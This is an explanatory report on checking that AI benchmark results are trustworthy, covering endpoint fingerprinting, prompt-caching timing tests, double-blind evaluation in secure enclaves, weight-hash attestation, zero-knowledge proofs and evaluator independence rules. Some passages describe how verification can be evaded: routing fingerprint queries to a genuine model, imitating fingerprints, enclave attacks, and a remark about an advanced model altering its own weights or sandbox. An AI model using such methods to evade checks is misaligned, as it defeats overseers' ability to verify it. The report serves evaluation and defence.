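Fang and colleagues tested every pairing of 16 commercial endpoints. They detected all 155 substitutions in which the replacement was cheaper or in the same price class, with no false alarms in 16 trials without a substitution. In simulations, a version of the method for mixed traffic detected 95 per cent of relays that substituted 15 per cent of requests. Once the auditor has built the question set, checking a relay that claims to sell GPT-6 Astra costs about 67 cents. In a field study, 7 of 28 endpoints gave answers inconsistent with the official model.

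*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) also found suspicious differences at unofficial resellers when it used the Model Equality test to compare them with official APIs. At one reseller, the answers sold as GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini were statistically distinct from OpenAI's own on both a mathematics and a science test. The paper warns that passing would not prove a reseller honest, because the test covers only the prompts the auditor used.

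These methods assume the official endpoint is genuine, which an evaluator ranking developers can't take for granted. An evaluator could adapt Fang and colleagues' method by building the question set through an anonymous account and then using it to test its known account. This should reveal whether the known account is getting a different model. It would probably miss extra reasoning effort on the same model, because more computation doesn't much change which obscure facts the weights contain.

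Other methods compare an endpoint's current outputs with its earlier ones. Chauvin and colleagues look for "border inputs", prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the model's first choice. At a temperature of zero, a model should always choose the likelier token, but the numerical noise that hides small changes from other tests makes it alternate between tied ones. A tiny change to the weights breaks the tie, and the endpoint stops returning one of the two tokens.

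Border inputs are easy to find. The auditor sends very short prompts three times each and keeps those that produce more than one answer. It then records 50 replies to each of five such prompts, and each later check takes only 15 short queries. Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on small open-weight models, including copies they had fine-tuned for a single step. The method rated an altered copy as more changed than an unaltered one 87 per cent of the time.

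They also monitored 53 commercial endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. In one case, Together AI's public changelog confirmed that the company had redirected requests for a Mistral model to a different, larger one. An hourly check would cost about 52 cents a year at those endpoints' prices. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes a similar monitoring service, which found large differences in stability between providers of the same model.

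An evaluator could run a check like this just before and just after a benchmark to see whether the model had changed. But Chauvin and colleagues excluded endpoints with an average price above 50 cents per million tokens, which rules out most leading models. The method also failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because the auditor could not see the first token. Developers of closed models often hide that reasoning. And a detected change could be anything from a new model to a software update that doesn't affect the score.

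Fingerprinting methods try to identify the model behind an endpoint. According to *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026), LLMmap distinguishes 42 model versions with over 95 per cent accuracy using eight specially written questions. *SLICE* (2026) describes IRIS, which asks the model for random numbers. Models are bad at producing random numbers, and each fails in a different way, so even one reply to a request for eight random digits can be strong evidence of which model answered.

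These questions are easy to recognise, so a provider could route them to the genuine model. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) adds that a provider can tune a weaker model to imitate a stronger one's fingerprint, and that similar behaviour can't establish that two models share the same weights. A more basic problem arises when the developer runs the endpoint, because "GPT-6.2 Astra" means whatever OpenAI serves under that name. An outsider can show that two accounts or two dates get different models, but has no independent standard for deciding which is the real one.

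### Prompt caching and stored prompts

Outsiders have detected some server behaviour that never appears in the text of a reply. One example is prompt caching, in which a server can keep the intermediate results from processing one prompt and reuse them for another with the same beginning. This makes the second reply start sooner.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, used that time difference to find caches. They tested statistically whether a server responded faster to prompts it might have cached than to new ones. They could also check whether customers shared a cache by sending a prompt from one account and timing it from another. They found caching at 8 of 17 providers, and 7 of those shared the cache between users.

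This kind of sharing exposes evaluators to other customers as well as to the provider. Someone who guessed the beginning of a benchmark prompt could send it, time the response, and learn whether anyone had sent it recently. Although none of this was visible in the replies, the risk to secret questions is small because the attacker must already know most of the text.

The audit also shows that a negative result is weak evidence. DeepSeek was known to use a cache, but the timing test did not find it. The other caches were detectable because the servers used the stored material while answering, and this saved enough time to measure.

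A log of prompts need not leave any such trace. A developer can save an evaluator's questions after sending the reply, and the reply's text, probabilities and response time will be the same as if it had deleted the questions. The reply also stays the same if an employee reads the log a week later. Sending more queries therefore can't show whether the developer keeps a log.

An evaluator could try to detect later use of its questions by including an invented fact in some of them and testing whether the developer's next models can reproduce it. If one did, that would be strong evidence that the prompts had reached its training data. A negative result would not rule out that the developer had stored the prompts or that people had read them.

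## Double-blind evaluation inside secure hardware

No outside test can show that a developer has deleted an evaluator's questions, so several research groups have tried to keep the developer from reading them. They load the model and the questions into a secure enclave, a protected part of a processor whose memory the machine's operator cannot read. If this works, the developer never sees the questions and the evaluator never sees the model's weights, so Google DeepMind and its partners call the method double-blind evaluation.

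*TRUCE* (2024), an early proposal for private benchmarks, classifies evaluation setups by whom each party must trust. An evaluator that uses an API must trust the model's owner with the questions. If the evaluator runs the model itself, the owner must trust it with the weights, which owners of closed models rarely do. In *Double Blind Evals* (2026), Trask, Messing and colleagues say they know of no outside evaluator that has received a leading closed model's weights to protect a benchmark. With an enclave, both sides mainly have to trust the chip's manufacturer.

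### Encrypted memory and signed software

The manufacturer burns unique secret numbers into each chip. The chip uses these numbers to derive a private key, with which it signs statements, and a matching public key. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for the public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.

The chip encrypts each enclave's memory with a separate key, which it creates when the enclave starts and destroys when the enclave stops. The memory is unreadable without that key, and no software, including the cloud company's, can read the key. Software inside the enclave encrypts whatever it writes to disk.

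The evaluator also needs to know what software is running inside the enclave, because encryption doesn't help if that software sends the questions to the developer. As the enclave starts, each layer of software measures the next before handing over control, from the firmware up to the application. The measurement is a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the software changes. The chip signs the measurements in a report, called an attestation, that identifies the running software.

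A valid signature shows only that a genuine chip is running software with a certain hash. That software could still copy every question to the developer. The evaluator also needs public source code and a reproducible build, meaning that anyone who compiles the source gets the same file, bit for bit. It can then read the code, compile it and compare the resulting hash with the signed one, or leave this work to someone else. Because all honest rebuilds produce the same hash, one person who publishes a mismatch is enough to expose a substitution.

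A dishonest operator could also save a report from last week, when the machine was running the approved software, and present it again after installing something else. To prevent this, the evaluator sends a nonce, a random number it has never used before, and accepts only a report that contains it. The enclave also puts a new public key in the report. The evaluator uses that key to set up an encrypted connection, so it knows the questions are going to the enclave that produced the report and not to another machine with a copy of the report.

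Even a fresh attestation report describes the software as it was when it loaded. In an example from Trask and colleagues, an enclave still allows remote logins, so an administrator could change the code after the chip has signed the hash. Enclaves therefore need a modified operating system with remote login, keyboard and screen disabled. The same example counts against their later speculation that an enclave would halt automatically if an advanced model altered its own weights or sandbox, because the hash would no longer match. The enclave would halt only if something kept measuring the weights and sandbox after they loaded.

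Users have to trust Intel or AMD for the lowest layers, such as the processor's microcode, because the source code for these layers is closed. Enclaves have also had security holes. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) cites side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from effects such as timing, as well as active attacks and manipulation of memory addresses. An enclave makes the questions much harder to read, but a determined attacker with access to the machine may still succeed.

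### The steps of a double-blind test

Enclaves were designed to protect one customer from a cloud company, but a double-blind test has to protect two users of the same machine from each other. Trask and colleagues do this with PySyft, open-source software from the non-profit OpenMined that manages what each side submits and approves.

Suppose the evaluator with 300 unpublished mathematics questions wants to test a closed model this way. The evaluator and the developer first agree to work together, and one of them rents a machine with an enclave. The renter can switch the machine off but has no other special power over it.

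The evaluator has to write its test code without seeing the model, so the developer can upload a mock version that accepts the same inputs and returns outputs of the same form but contains nothing secret. The evaluator may also upload mock questions for the developer. If the model uses a standard interface, the developer can name that interface instead of uploading a mock model.

Each side then requests an attestation and checks it independently. If the measurements match what that side expects, it uploads its real material through an encrypted connection. The developer sends the weights and the inference code, which runs the model, and the evaluator sends the questions and the code that marks the answers.

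Next, each side reviews the other's code, which is a problem when the code is a trade secret. Inference code can reveal how a model is built, but an evaluator that approves code it can't read might approve a program that leaks the questions. The proposed solution is to let the developer hide sections of code that use only operations on an agreed allow-list. Even a secret model consists largely of elementary operations, such as adding two arrays of numbers, that are available in public libraries like PyTorch. The list includes only operations that cannot send data out of the enclave, and a program checks that the hidden sections use nothing else. The evaluator can hide parts of its marking code on the same terms.

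The enclave runs the test only after both sides have approved the code. It then releases the result only to the recipients they agreed on, because a developer that received the model's full answers could often work out the questions. After that, the enclave shuts down. Reviewing the evaluator's code also tells the developer in advance what the code can do, which gives it some of the assurance it would otherwise get from monitoring API traffic.

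One disadvantage of keeping the test secret is that fewer people can find mistakes in it. *TRUCE* raises the difficulty of auditing a benchmark's quality without being allowed to see it. Secrecy made errors in FrontierMath harder to find, even though OpenAI had most of the problems. A double-blind evaluator would need a separate reviewer, bound to secrecy, to check its questions.

### From GPT-2 to Gemini

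OpenMined first tried the procedure across two organisations in 2024, with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues explain in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the test used substitutes for both sides' secrets. GPT-2, an old model that anyone can download, replaced one of Anthropic's models, and five rows of the biology dataset CAMEL-bio replaced the institute's confidential questions. The enclave ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud, with an AMD processor and an Nvidia H100.

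The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the model and returning the results took 71 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time preparing and approving the test. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) adds that the enclave produced certificates showing it had run only code that both sides had approved. But neither side had any secrets at stake, and the evaluator could see the model's entire architecture, so the trial was mainly practice in how two organisations would agree on a test.

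The first pilot with real secrets came two years later. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced it for Google DeepMind on 27 August in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, and *Double Blind Evals* gives the technical details. The pilot used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small, cheap model.

The first evaluator, the non-profit AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), used prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* describes 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private test prompts in each language. The pilot used a separate reserve of prompts that no model had processed, on subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and hate speech. AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the answers and had its own staff assess them. Singapore's AI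 Safety Institute then tested the same model with its own private prompts, designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the responses.

Both tests ran on Google's cloud. An Intel processor encrypted the main memory, and the model ran on a single Nvidia H100, which has its own confidential mode. Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead at less than 5 per cent, citing a 2023 article by Nvidia, but do not report a measurement from the pilot.

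The paper also reports no scores, running times or costs. It shows that a developer and two outside evaluators were willing to put real secrets into one enclave and could get a test to run there, but not how safe Gemini is or how it compares with other models. A useful next experiment would be to give half of the unused prompts to the model in an enclave and the other half to the same model through its API. A large difference between the scores would suggest that Google's API was serving something other than the model in the enclave.

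Running a leading model would take much more hardware. Trask and colleagues say that enclaves will have to span clusters of machines to hold models with trillions of parameters. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* warned that this creates a new weakness, because the timing of messages between processors could reveal details of the model. For now, though, the 2026 paper describes legal agreements and code review as a bigger obstacle than computing power.

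### Google's place in the guarantee

In announcing the pilot, Isaac and colleagues wrote that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts." The paper, written by 30 people, half of whom work at Google, makes a more qualified claim.

Google's engineers would have had to rebuild Gemini's inference code to make it run entirely on open-source components, which the team decided was too much work for the pilot. The enclave therefore contained some proprietary code that AVERI could not inspect and the allow-list did not cover. The team told AVERI, which accepted the arrangement. This code could in principle have passed on a prompt, but the risk was reduced because the model server communicated through Unix domain sockets, which connect programs on the same machine, and so did not need network access.

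AVERI also could not rebuild the enclave's operating system. Google publishes the source and the expected measurements, and outsiders have validated the build process. But each build uses Google's private signing keys, so nobody else can produce an identical copy. AVERI could confirm that the enclave was running the version Google had named, but it had to rely on Google and the outside validators for the claim that this version came from the published source.

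Finally, Google's own services signed and verified the attestation. In the general procedure, each participant checks the chip manufacturer's signature independently, so no one has to trust a central service. The user's data then stays secret unless the cloud company and the chip manufacturer collude against the user. This is less reassuring when the cloud company has an interest in the data, as it did in the pilot, where it also owned the model under test. The 2024 trial divided these roles better. Microsoft supplied the cloud, Microsoft and Nvidia checked the attestation, and Anthropic did neither.

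The pilot still protected the prompts much better than a promise of zero data retention. The prompts never entered Google's ordinary API logs, so an engineer could not have added them to a training set by mistake. To read them deliberately, someone at Google would have had to hide a leak in the uninspected code or tamper with a security service that Google also sells to other customers. Either would be riskier than reading a log, and harder to explain as an accident. But the evaluators still had to trust Google not to do either, and the method is supposed to remove the need for that trust.

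Some of this could be fixed without new technology. Google could run the test on another company's cloud, or let the evaluator verify Intel's signature directly. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating a test on enclaves from several manufacturers, so that each reader can choose which attestation to trust. But this puts the secrets in several places, and breaking one enclave is enough to expose them.

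Inspecting code does not guarantee security, even when all of it is open. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes a November attack on NEAR AI, a company that runs open-weight models in enclaves for customers. The attacker exploited a flaw in SGLang, the open-source program serving the model, and a second flaw in NEAR's own software. Volunteer reviewers had noticed in August that part of SGLang had no password, but they missed both flaws. At Phala, another such company, attackers breached a server running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. An evaluator therefore needs skilled reviewers as well as access to the code, and must check the attestation of the specific machine it will use.

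### Matching the tested model to the one on sale

An enclave could keep the questions secret and still test the wrong model. The developer chooses which weights to upload, and the allow-list doesn't prevent it from uploading a version made for the test. Trask and colleagues describe how the weights entered the enclave, but they don't describe a published record identifying those weights. A customer who uses Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite through Google's API therefore can't check whether it is the model AVERI tested.

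Schnabl and colleagues propose to close this gap with a published hash. Let $M$ be the weights, $A$ the evaluator's code and questions, and $R$ the result. The enclave computes the hashes $H(M)$ and $H(A)$, runs the test, and publishes a signed record of

$$\big(H(M),\; H(A),\; R\big)$$

in a public log. When a customer later uses the model, it runs in another enclave, which downloads the record and computes the hash of the weights it has received, $H(M')$. If $H(M') \neq H(M)$, it refuses to start. Otherwise it sends the customer a signed statement with each answer, linking the weights, the prompt, the answer and the test result. Finding two different sets of weights with the same hash is practically impossible, so a match means that the customer is using the tested weights.

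The hash reveals nothing about how the developer built the model. It identifies the model version, like the arbitrary version ID that Bucknall and colleagues suggested, but the evaluator no longer has to trust the developer to attach the right one. Had OpenAI published hashes for o3, anyone could have seen on release day that the version with the record FrontierMath score was not the one on sale. Publishing $H(A)$ also commits the evaluator to its questions, since someone could show if it changed them afterwards.

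Matching weights are not enough if other parts of the service differ. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 would have the same weight hash, but Fable's classifiers lowered its scores considerably on some tests. The record would also have to cover the classifiers, system prompt and routing software. An update to any of them would break the match and require a new test. Developers would find this burdensome, but customers had good reason to want a new test after Anthropic changed Fable's cybersecurity classifier in July.

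The scheme also requires developers to serve ordinary customers from enclaves. Miller reports that OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing private inference, which lets customers check an attestation before sending a prompt. Miller also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both published white papers on it. Private inference is mainly meant to protect customers' data, but the same attestation could include a hash of the model.

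Schnabl and colleagues built a working prototype on Amazon's enclaves, which at the time required running the model on a CPU instead of a GPU. They used Llama 3.1 8B with its weights reduced to four bits each.

| | Enclave | Same processor, no enclave | Graphics chip, no enclave |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Accuracy on MMLU | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

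The paper's introduction gives the enclave's overhead as 2.2 times relative to ordinary processors and 21.7 times relative to graphics chips, but the second figure compares the unprotected processor with the graphics chip. The enclave's overhead relative to the graphics chip was about 48 times, and it would need 15 hours to produce 100,000 tokens. Schnabl and colleagues expect that an enclave with a graphics chip could reduce the overhead to about five times, and Nvidia's figure for the H100 is far lower. Most of the prototype's overhead therefore came from its hardware, so it is a poor guide to the overhead of a test like the Gemini pilot.

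The lower accuracy is a separate problem. The graphics chip ran the model at sixteen bits per weight and with a different context size, so the two tests were not quite the same. For models too large for an enclave, Schnabl and colleagues propose that the enclave make a smaller copy and sign a record that the copy came from the original. They argue that testing the copy is then a valid approximation of testing the original. But the record proves only where the copy came from, not that it scores like the original, and a difference of 7.5 points would be enough to reorder many rankings.

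### Zero-knowledge proofs

Zero-knowledge proofs can also tie a score to a set of weights, without requiring trust in a chip manufacturer. Such a proof lets one party convince another that it ran a computation correctly without revealing some of the data it used. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applies this to benchmarks. The developer publishes a cryptographic commitment to its weights, which works much like a hash, then runs the model on a public test and produces a proof that the committed weights gave the stated score. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights.

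This would be a good defence against model substitution, but it would not hide the evaluator's questions from the developer. Producing the proof requires running the model, and the developer won't give the weights to anyone else, so the developer must have the questions. *Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2022) describes a version that hides both the weights and the inputs from whoever checks the proof, revealing only their hashes, but whoever produces the proof still has the inputs. Bucknall and colleagues make a similar criticism of two proposals for auditing with zero-knowledge proofs, both of which assume that the model's owner can see the whole audit.

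Proofs have also been very slow for large models, though they are quickly getting faster. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) timed zkLLM, a system from 2024, on Llama 2 7B. Proving one run of the model took 388 seconds, and checking the proof took 2.4 seconds. The paper proposes a method that takes milliseconds, which checks values along a path through the network. However, each proof would reveal a small part of the developer's secret model weights. *NanoZK* (2026) proves a model layer by layer, but it measured complete layers only on very small networks and extrapolated to the size of GPT-2.

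*Sable* (2026) handles a much larger model, proving a run of Qwen2.5-32B on about 4,000 tokens in 92 seconds on one graphics card. At that speed, proofs for 300 questions of similar length would take less than eight hours, which is practical for a benchmark. The first proof on a new machine takes about 24 minutes longer because the software has to compile. The developer computes the commitment to the weights separately, once per release. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which concerns proofs about how a model was trained, also treats the commitment as a one-time step that later audits can share. But Sable does not have a zero-knowledge mode yet, so its proofs don't guarantee that the weights stay secret, and a developer of a closed model could not safely publish the proofs.

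| Method | Model tested | Reported cost | Protects the weights | Hides questions from the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini pilot (Trask and colleagues) | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Under 5% overhead, from Nvidia | Yes | Yes, if Google is honest |
| Attestable Audits (Schnabl and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 8B, 4-bit | About 48 times a graphics chip | Yes | Yes |
| zkLLM | Llama 2 7B | 388 seconds per proof | Yes | No |
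| *Sable* | Qwen2.5-32B | 92 seconds per proof | Not yet | No |

A proof would be the stronger evidence for a public benchmark because it does not depend on the chip manufacturer or the cloud company, but only the enclave protects the evaluator when the test is unpublished. NIST is working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both developers and the owners of test data, and intends to use the results in voluntary standards.

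## Agreements on independence, disclosure and publication

A double-blind test can keep an evaluator's questions secret, but the evaluator needs the developer's consent to run it, and the developer can refuse the next one. METR has admitted that its need for good relations with companies shaped its Frontier Risk Report. Since late 2025, evaluators have tried to protect their independence with a common standard, conflict-of-interest policies and written agreements with developers. Readers now learn much more about who paid for an evaluation and whether the developer removed anything from it, but the agreements do less to protect an evaluator that worries it will not be invited to evaluate again.

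### The AEF-1 standard

The AI Evaluator Forum is a network of outside evaluators. Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems and builds tools for overseeing them, founded and chairs the network, according to Transluce's *Governance*. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists METR, RAND, SecureBio and AVERI among the other founding members. AVERI tested Gemini in Google DeepMind's double-blind pilot. In December 2025 the Forum published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. The European AI Office has endorsed the standard's key provisions.

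An evaluator applies AEF-1 to one evaluation at a time and fills in a checklist. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises the standard's requirements. The evaluator needs at least open-ended query access to the model, and ideally access to its internals. It needs enough computing power to explore and repeat its tests, and enough time to be thorough. It must also control the scope and methods of the evaluation and the presentation of the results.

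The minimum for access is low, because an ordinary API account meets it, despite the risks of testing through one.

AEF-1 also covers the relationship between the two organisations. Under section 2.2, the developer must not have exercised "organizational or financial control over the evaluator". Section 2.3 requires the evaluator to publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy, and section 2.4 requires it to disclose potential conflicts, such as shares in the developer or staff who also work there. Most of these conflicts do not disqualify an evaluator that discloses them. But even a disclosure rule alone would have changed the FrontierMath affair, because Epoch could hardly have complied with it under the secrecy terms of its contract with OpenAI.

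Evaluators largely wrote the standard that applies to them. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) credits it to Stosz, Elmgren, Foster and others, who include staff of Transluce, METR and SecureBio. They know better than most which terms developers resist, but they also had an interest in a standard their own organisations could meet.

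### Transluce's sources of income

Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, last updated in November 2026, is the kind of policy that section 2.3 requires. It discloses that 6 per cent of Transluce's revenue in 2025 came from OpenAI employees and 32 per cent from Anthropic employees, all as unrestricted donations from their personal holdings. Transluce received nothing from the companies themselves and had carried out no paid evaluations.

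These percentages are more informative than a list of donors because a reader can work out that Transluce would have lost nearly a third of its income if Anthropic's employees had stopped giving. But the 38 per cent is an incomplete measure of Transluce's ties to the industry, because the policy counts only people who worked for a developer when they donated. The figure would exclude someone who left Anthropic with valuable stock and donated a month later.

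Personal donations from a developer's employees probably create a weaker conflict of interest than a contract with the developer would. Employees who give their own money do not speak for the company, and several donors would have to stop at once to do the evaluator much harm. But people whose wealth is mostly shares in a developer have a reason to care about what an evaluator publishes, and they would have less money to give if the shares fell.

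Transluce may accept payment from developers in future, for evaluations or products, as long as it discloses any paid evaluation. It refuses funding that would give anyone editorial control and does not hold shares in AI developers. Staff who work for a developer, or who have a "significant financial interest" in one, cannot evaluate that developer's systems. The same applies if the interest belongs to a spouse or dependant. The policy does not define "significant", so Transluce has some discretion over who must withdraw.

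When Transluce publishes findings about a system, it also discloses any funding from the developer's immediate competitors or their employees. That rule became important in November, when OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, chose Transluce as one of its embedded evaluators. Transluce had recently received 32 per cent of its income from Anthropic's employees.

### The Forum's terms for embedded evaluators

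An embedded evaluator works inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to such an arrangement and urged other developers to do the same. The leaders of several other AI companies supported the idea.

On 18 September the AI Evaluator Forum responded with an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which more than 200 people have since signed. They include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and, in a personal capacity, the heads of Vals AI and Artificial Analysis. Many signatories work for organisations that might do the embedded work, so they have a stake in it, though they also know what it requires.

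The letter goes further than the parts of AEF-1 on ownership and conflicts. It proposes that no frontier AI company should own or govern an embedded evaluator, or have other significant business with it, and that no payment should depend on the findings. Each developer should admit several evaluators and let them say where they disagree. Evaluators should have the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, and should be able to speak directly to the board and publish their findings and evidence. The company may ask for redactions only through a time-limited process, and only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety.

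Another condition is protection from retaliation. The letter mentions retaliatory lawsuits and calls for funding arrangements that let evaluators reach unflattering conclusions without fearing for their income. It does not specifically mention loss of access. A developer that ended an arrangement because of a bad report would be retaliating, but it could say that the project had finished or that it wanted different expertise, and an outsider would struggle to prove otherwise.

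The letter protects the company's secrets better than the evaluator's, because none of its five conditions stops a developer from reading the evaluator's test questions. This may not matter much for an assessment of a company's safety practices, but a benchmark maker would want that protection before sending unpublished questions to a developer's system.

### Anthropic's and OpenAI's arrangements

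Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving METR employee-like access. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reported that the team had six members, whose conclusions Anthropic could not veto. Anthropic explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it would instead let evaluators see the information and publish reasoned conclusions. Anthropic can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

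Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial part fairly well, since it takes no payment, but it meets the operational part less clearly. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic supplied the team's equipment and workspace, which METR needs for this particular work, though not to keep operating.

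OpenAI followed in mid-November with four embedded assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication.

"Confidential information" is a broader ground for redaction than the Forum's list, because a company can treat almost anything internal as confidential. Delay can also make a critical report less useful, since most customers will already have decided whether to use a new model if the report appears several months after the launch. OpenAI's arrangement includes four organisations, which should make it harder for the company to influence them all or to dismiss their findings as one group's opinion.

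METR's presence in both companies may also help. If one withdrew access, METR would still have access to the other. It would also have more to lose by appearing lenient than an evaluator working with only one company. But if METR's relationship with one company broke down, the other might become more cautious about its own arrangement.

### METR's redacted evidence

METR's first large assessment under these conditions, published on 5 November, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the practical details. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, so the work began before the October announcement. It took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks. They interviewed Anthropic's staff about fifteen times and studied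 internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic provided free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times that rate. The estimate relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is based on benchmark scores and showed progress since October 2025 to be 1.9 times as fast as before. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures might have been too low, or that other companies tuned their models more closely to benchmarks.

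Readers can do little to settle the question themselves. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". That reason is serious, particularly in a report about how to do AI research faster, and it might qualify under the Forum's exception for intellectual property. But a right to redact any non-public information goes well beyond that exception.

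METR negotiated the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers who know that most of the best evidence is missing can at least treat the conclusion as METR's expert judgement rather than a result that others could check. This is a considerable improvement on FrontierMath, where for a time the public did not know that there was anything to disclose.

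The distinction in the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) applies here. METR's access gave it evidence, while the public got METR's conclusions and some of the evidence behind them. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, which is in early talks to evaluate Anthropic, told TechCrunch that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Outsiders can't repeat an analysis of redacted data, but another evaluator with similar access could, which is a good argument for the Forum's condition that developers admit more than one evaluator.

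METR did use its freedom to disagree. On the same day, it published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers a report Anthropic had issued in August. METR agreed that Anthropic's models in mid-July had posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. An evaluator that only wanted to please its host could easily have left that out. But the disagreement was fairly mild, and it doesn't show what would happen after a report that seriously threatened Anthropic's business.

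Only a week passed between the end of METR's work at Anthropic and publication, so the redactions did not cause a long delay.

Embedded evaluators could also answer many of the questions that rankings through an API leave open. Someone with a senior employee's access could check the routing software to see whether a benchmark maker's account gets the same model as other customers' accounts, or search the logs for the benchmark's questions. METR's November reports addressed other subjects. A published report on this kind of inspection would need much less confidential detail, because the main result could be a yes or no.

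### Gaps in the disclosure rules

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), the most detailed criticism of the Forum, the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman argued that its twelve members were too closely tied to the industry for the public to consider them independent. Billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that support evaluators, and staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if charities connected with BP and Shell funded the organisations that assessed oil companies.

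Bak-Coleman asks whether a reasonable outsider would trust the evaluators given these ties, a test that METR uses in its own conflict-of-interest policy, but does not claim that the ties have changed any particular finding. The supporting network diagram calls for some caution because Bak-Coleman made it with extensive help from AI and invited corrections. A link in such a diagram can also represent anything from a large current grant to a job that someone left years ago.

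People involved in the Forum responded by pointing to AEF-1. In a second post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) therefore looked for loopholes in the standard. One is that the checklist asks only whether staff on an evaluation "simultaneously" work for the developer or a direct competitor. It has no specific question about a job that ended last month, past consulting or a pending offer. The journal PNAS, by comparison, asks authors about the previous 48 months.

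The loophole has affected two of METR's checklists. A member of METR's staff left OpenAI and then contributed to the Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, but the report's AEF-1 checklist does not mention the earlier job. During METR's later assessment of Anthropic, one evaluator was discussing a job with the company, and the checklist still recorded "No" under simultaneous employment. Bak-Coleman's source for the job talks is METR's own list of disclosures in the same report, so METR told readers about the conflict even though the checklist question did not require it. This reflects well on METR, but a less candid evaluator could have correctly answered "No" without disclosing the talks.

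Another gap in section 2.2 is that it bars control by the developer under test but not by a rival, although section 2.4 would require an evaluator to disclose a rival's shares. Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four embedded assessors. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, though nothing in the public announcements suggests that it controls the company. Two of the four assessors, Goodfire and Transluce, have received money from Anthropic or its employees. OpenAI chose them anyway, so it presumably did not expect them to be unfair. The September letter goes further than AEF-1 by ruling out ownership by any frontier AI company.

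| Possible conflict | AEF-1 | Transluce's policy | September letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer controls the evaluator | Not allowed | Funders get no editorial control | Not allowed |
| Staff member also works for the developer | Disclose | Withdraw | Disclose and mitigate |
| Staff member has a job offer from the developer | No specific question | No specific rule | Disclose and mitigate |
| Evaluator hopes for further access | No specific question | No specific rule | Protection from retaliation |

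Most of these gaps would be easy to close. The Forum could ask about the past four years instead of the present, and add questions about job offers and competitors. The gap in the last row is harder to close, because every evaluator that plans to test a developer's next model hopes for further access and would answer a checklist question about it the same way.

### Future access as a lever

Bak-Coleman illustrates the problem by imagining an evaluator who writes a favourable report for fear that a less than glowing one will mean no job and no further invitations. The developer in the example never makes a threat. A rule against payment wouldn't help, because the evaluator wants the next assignment.

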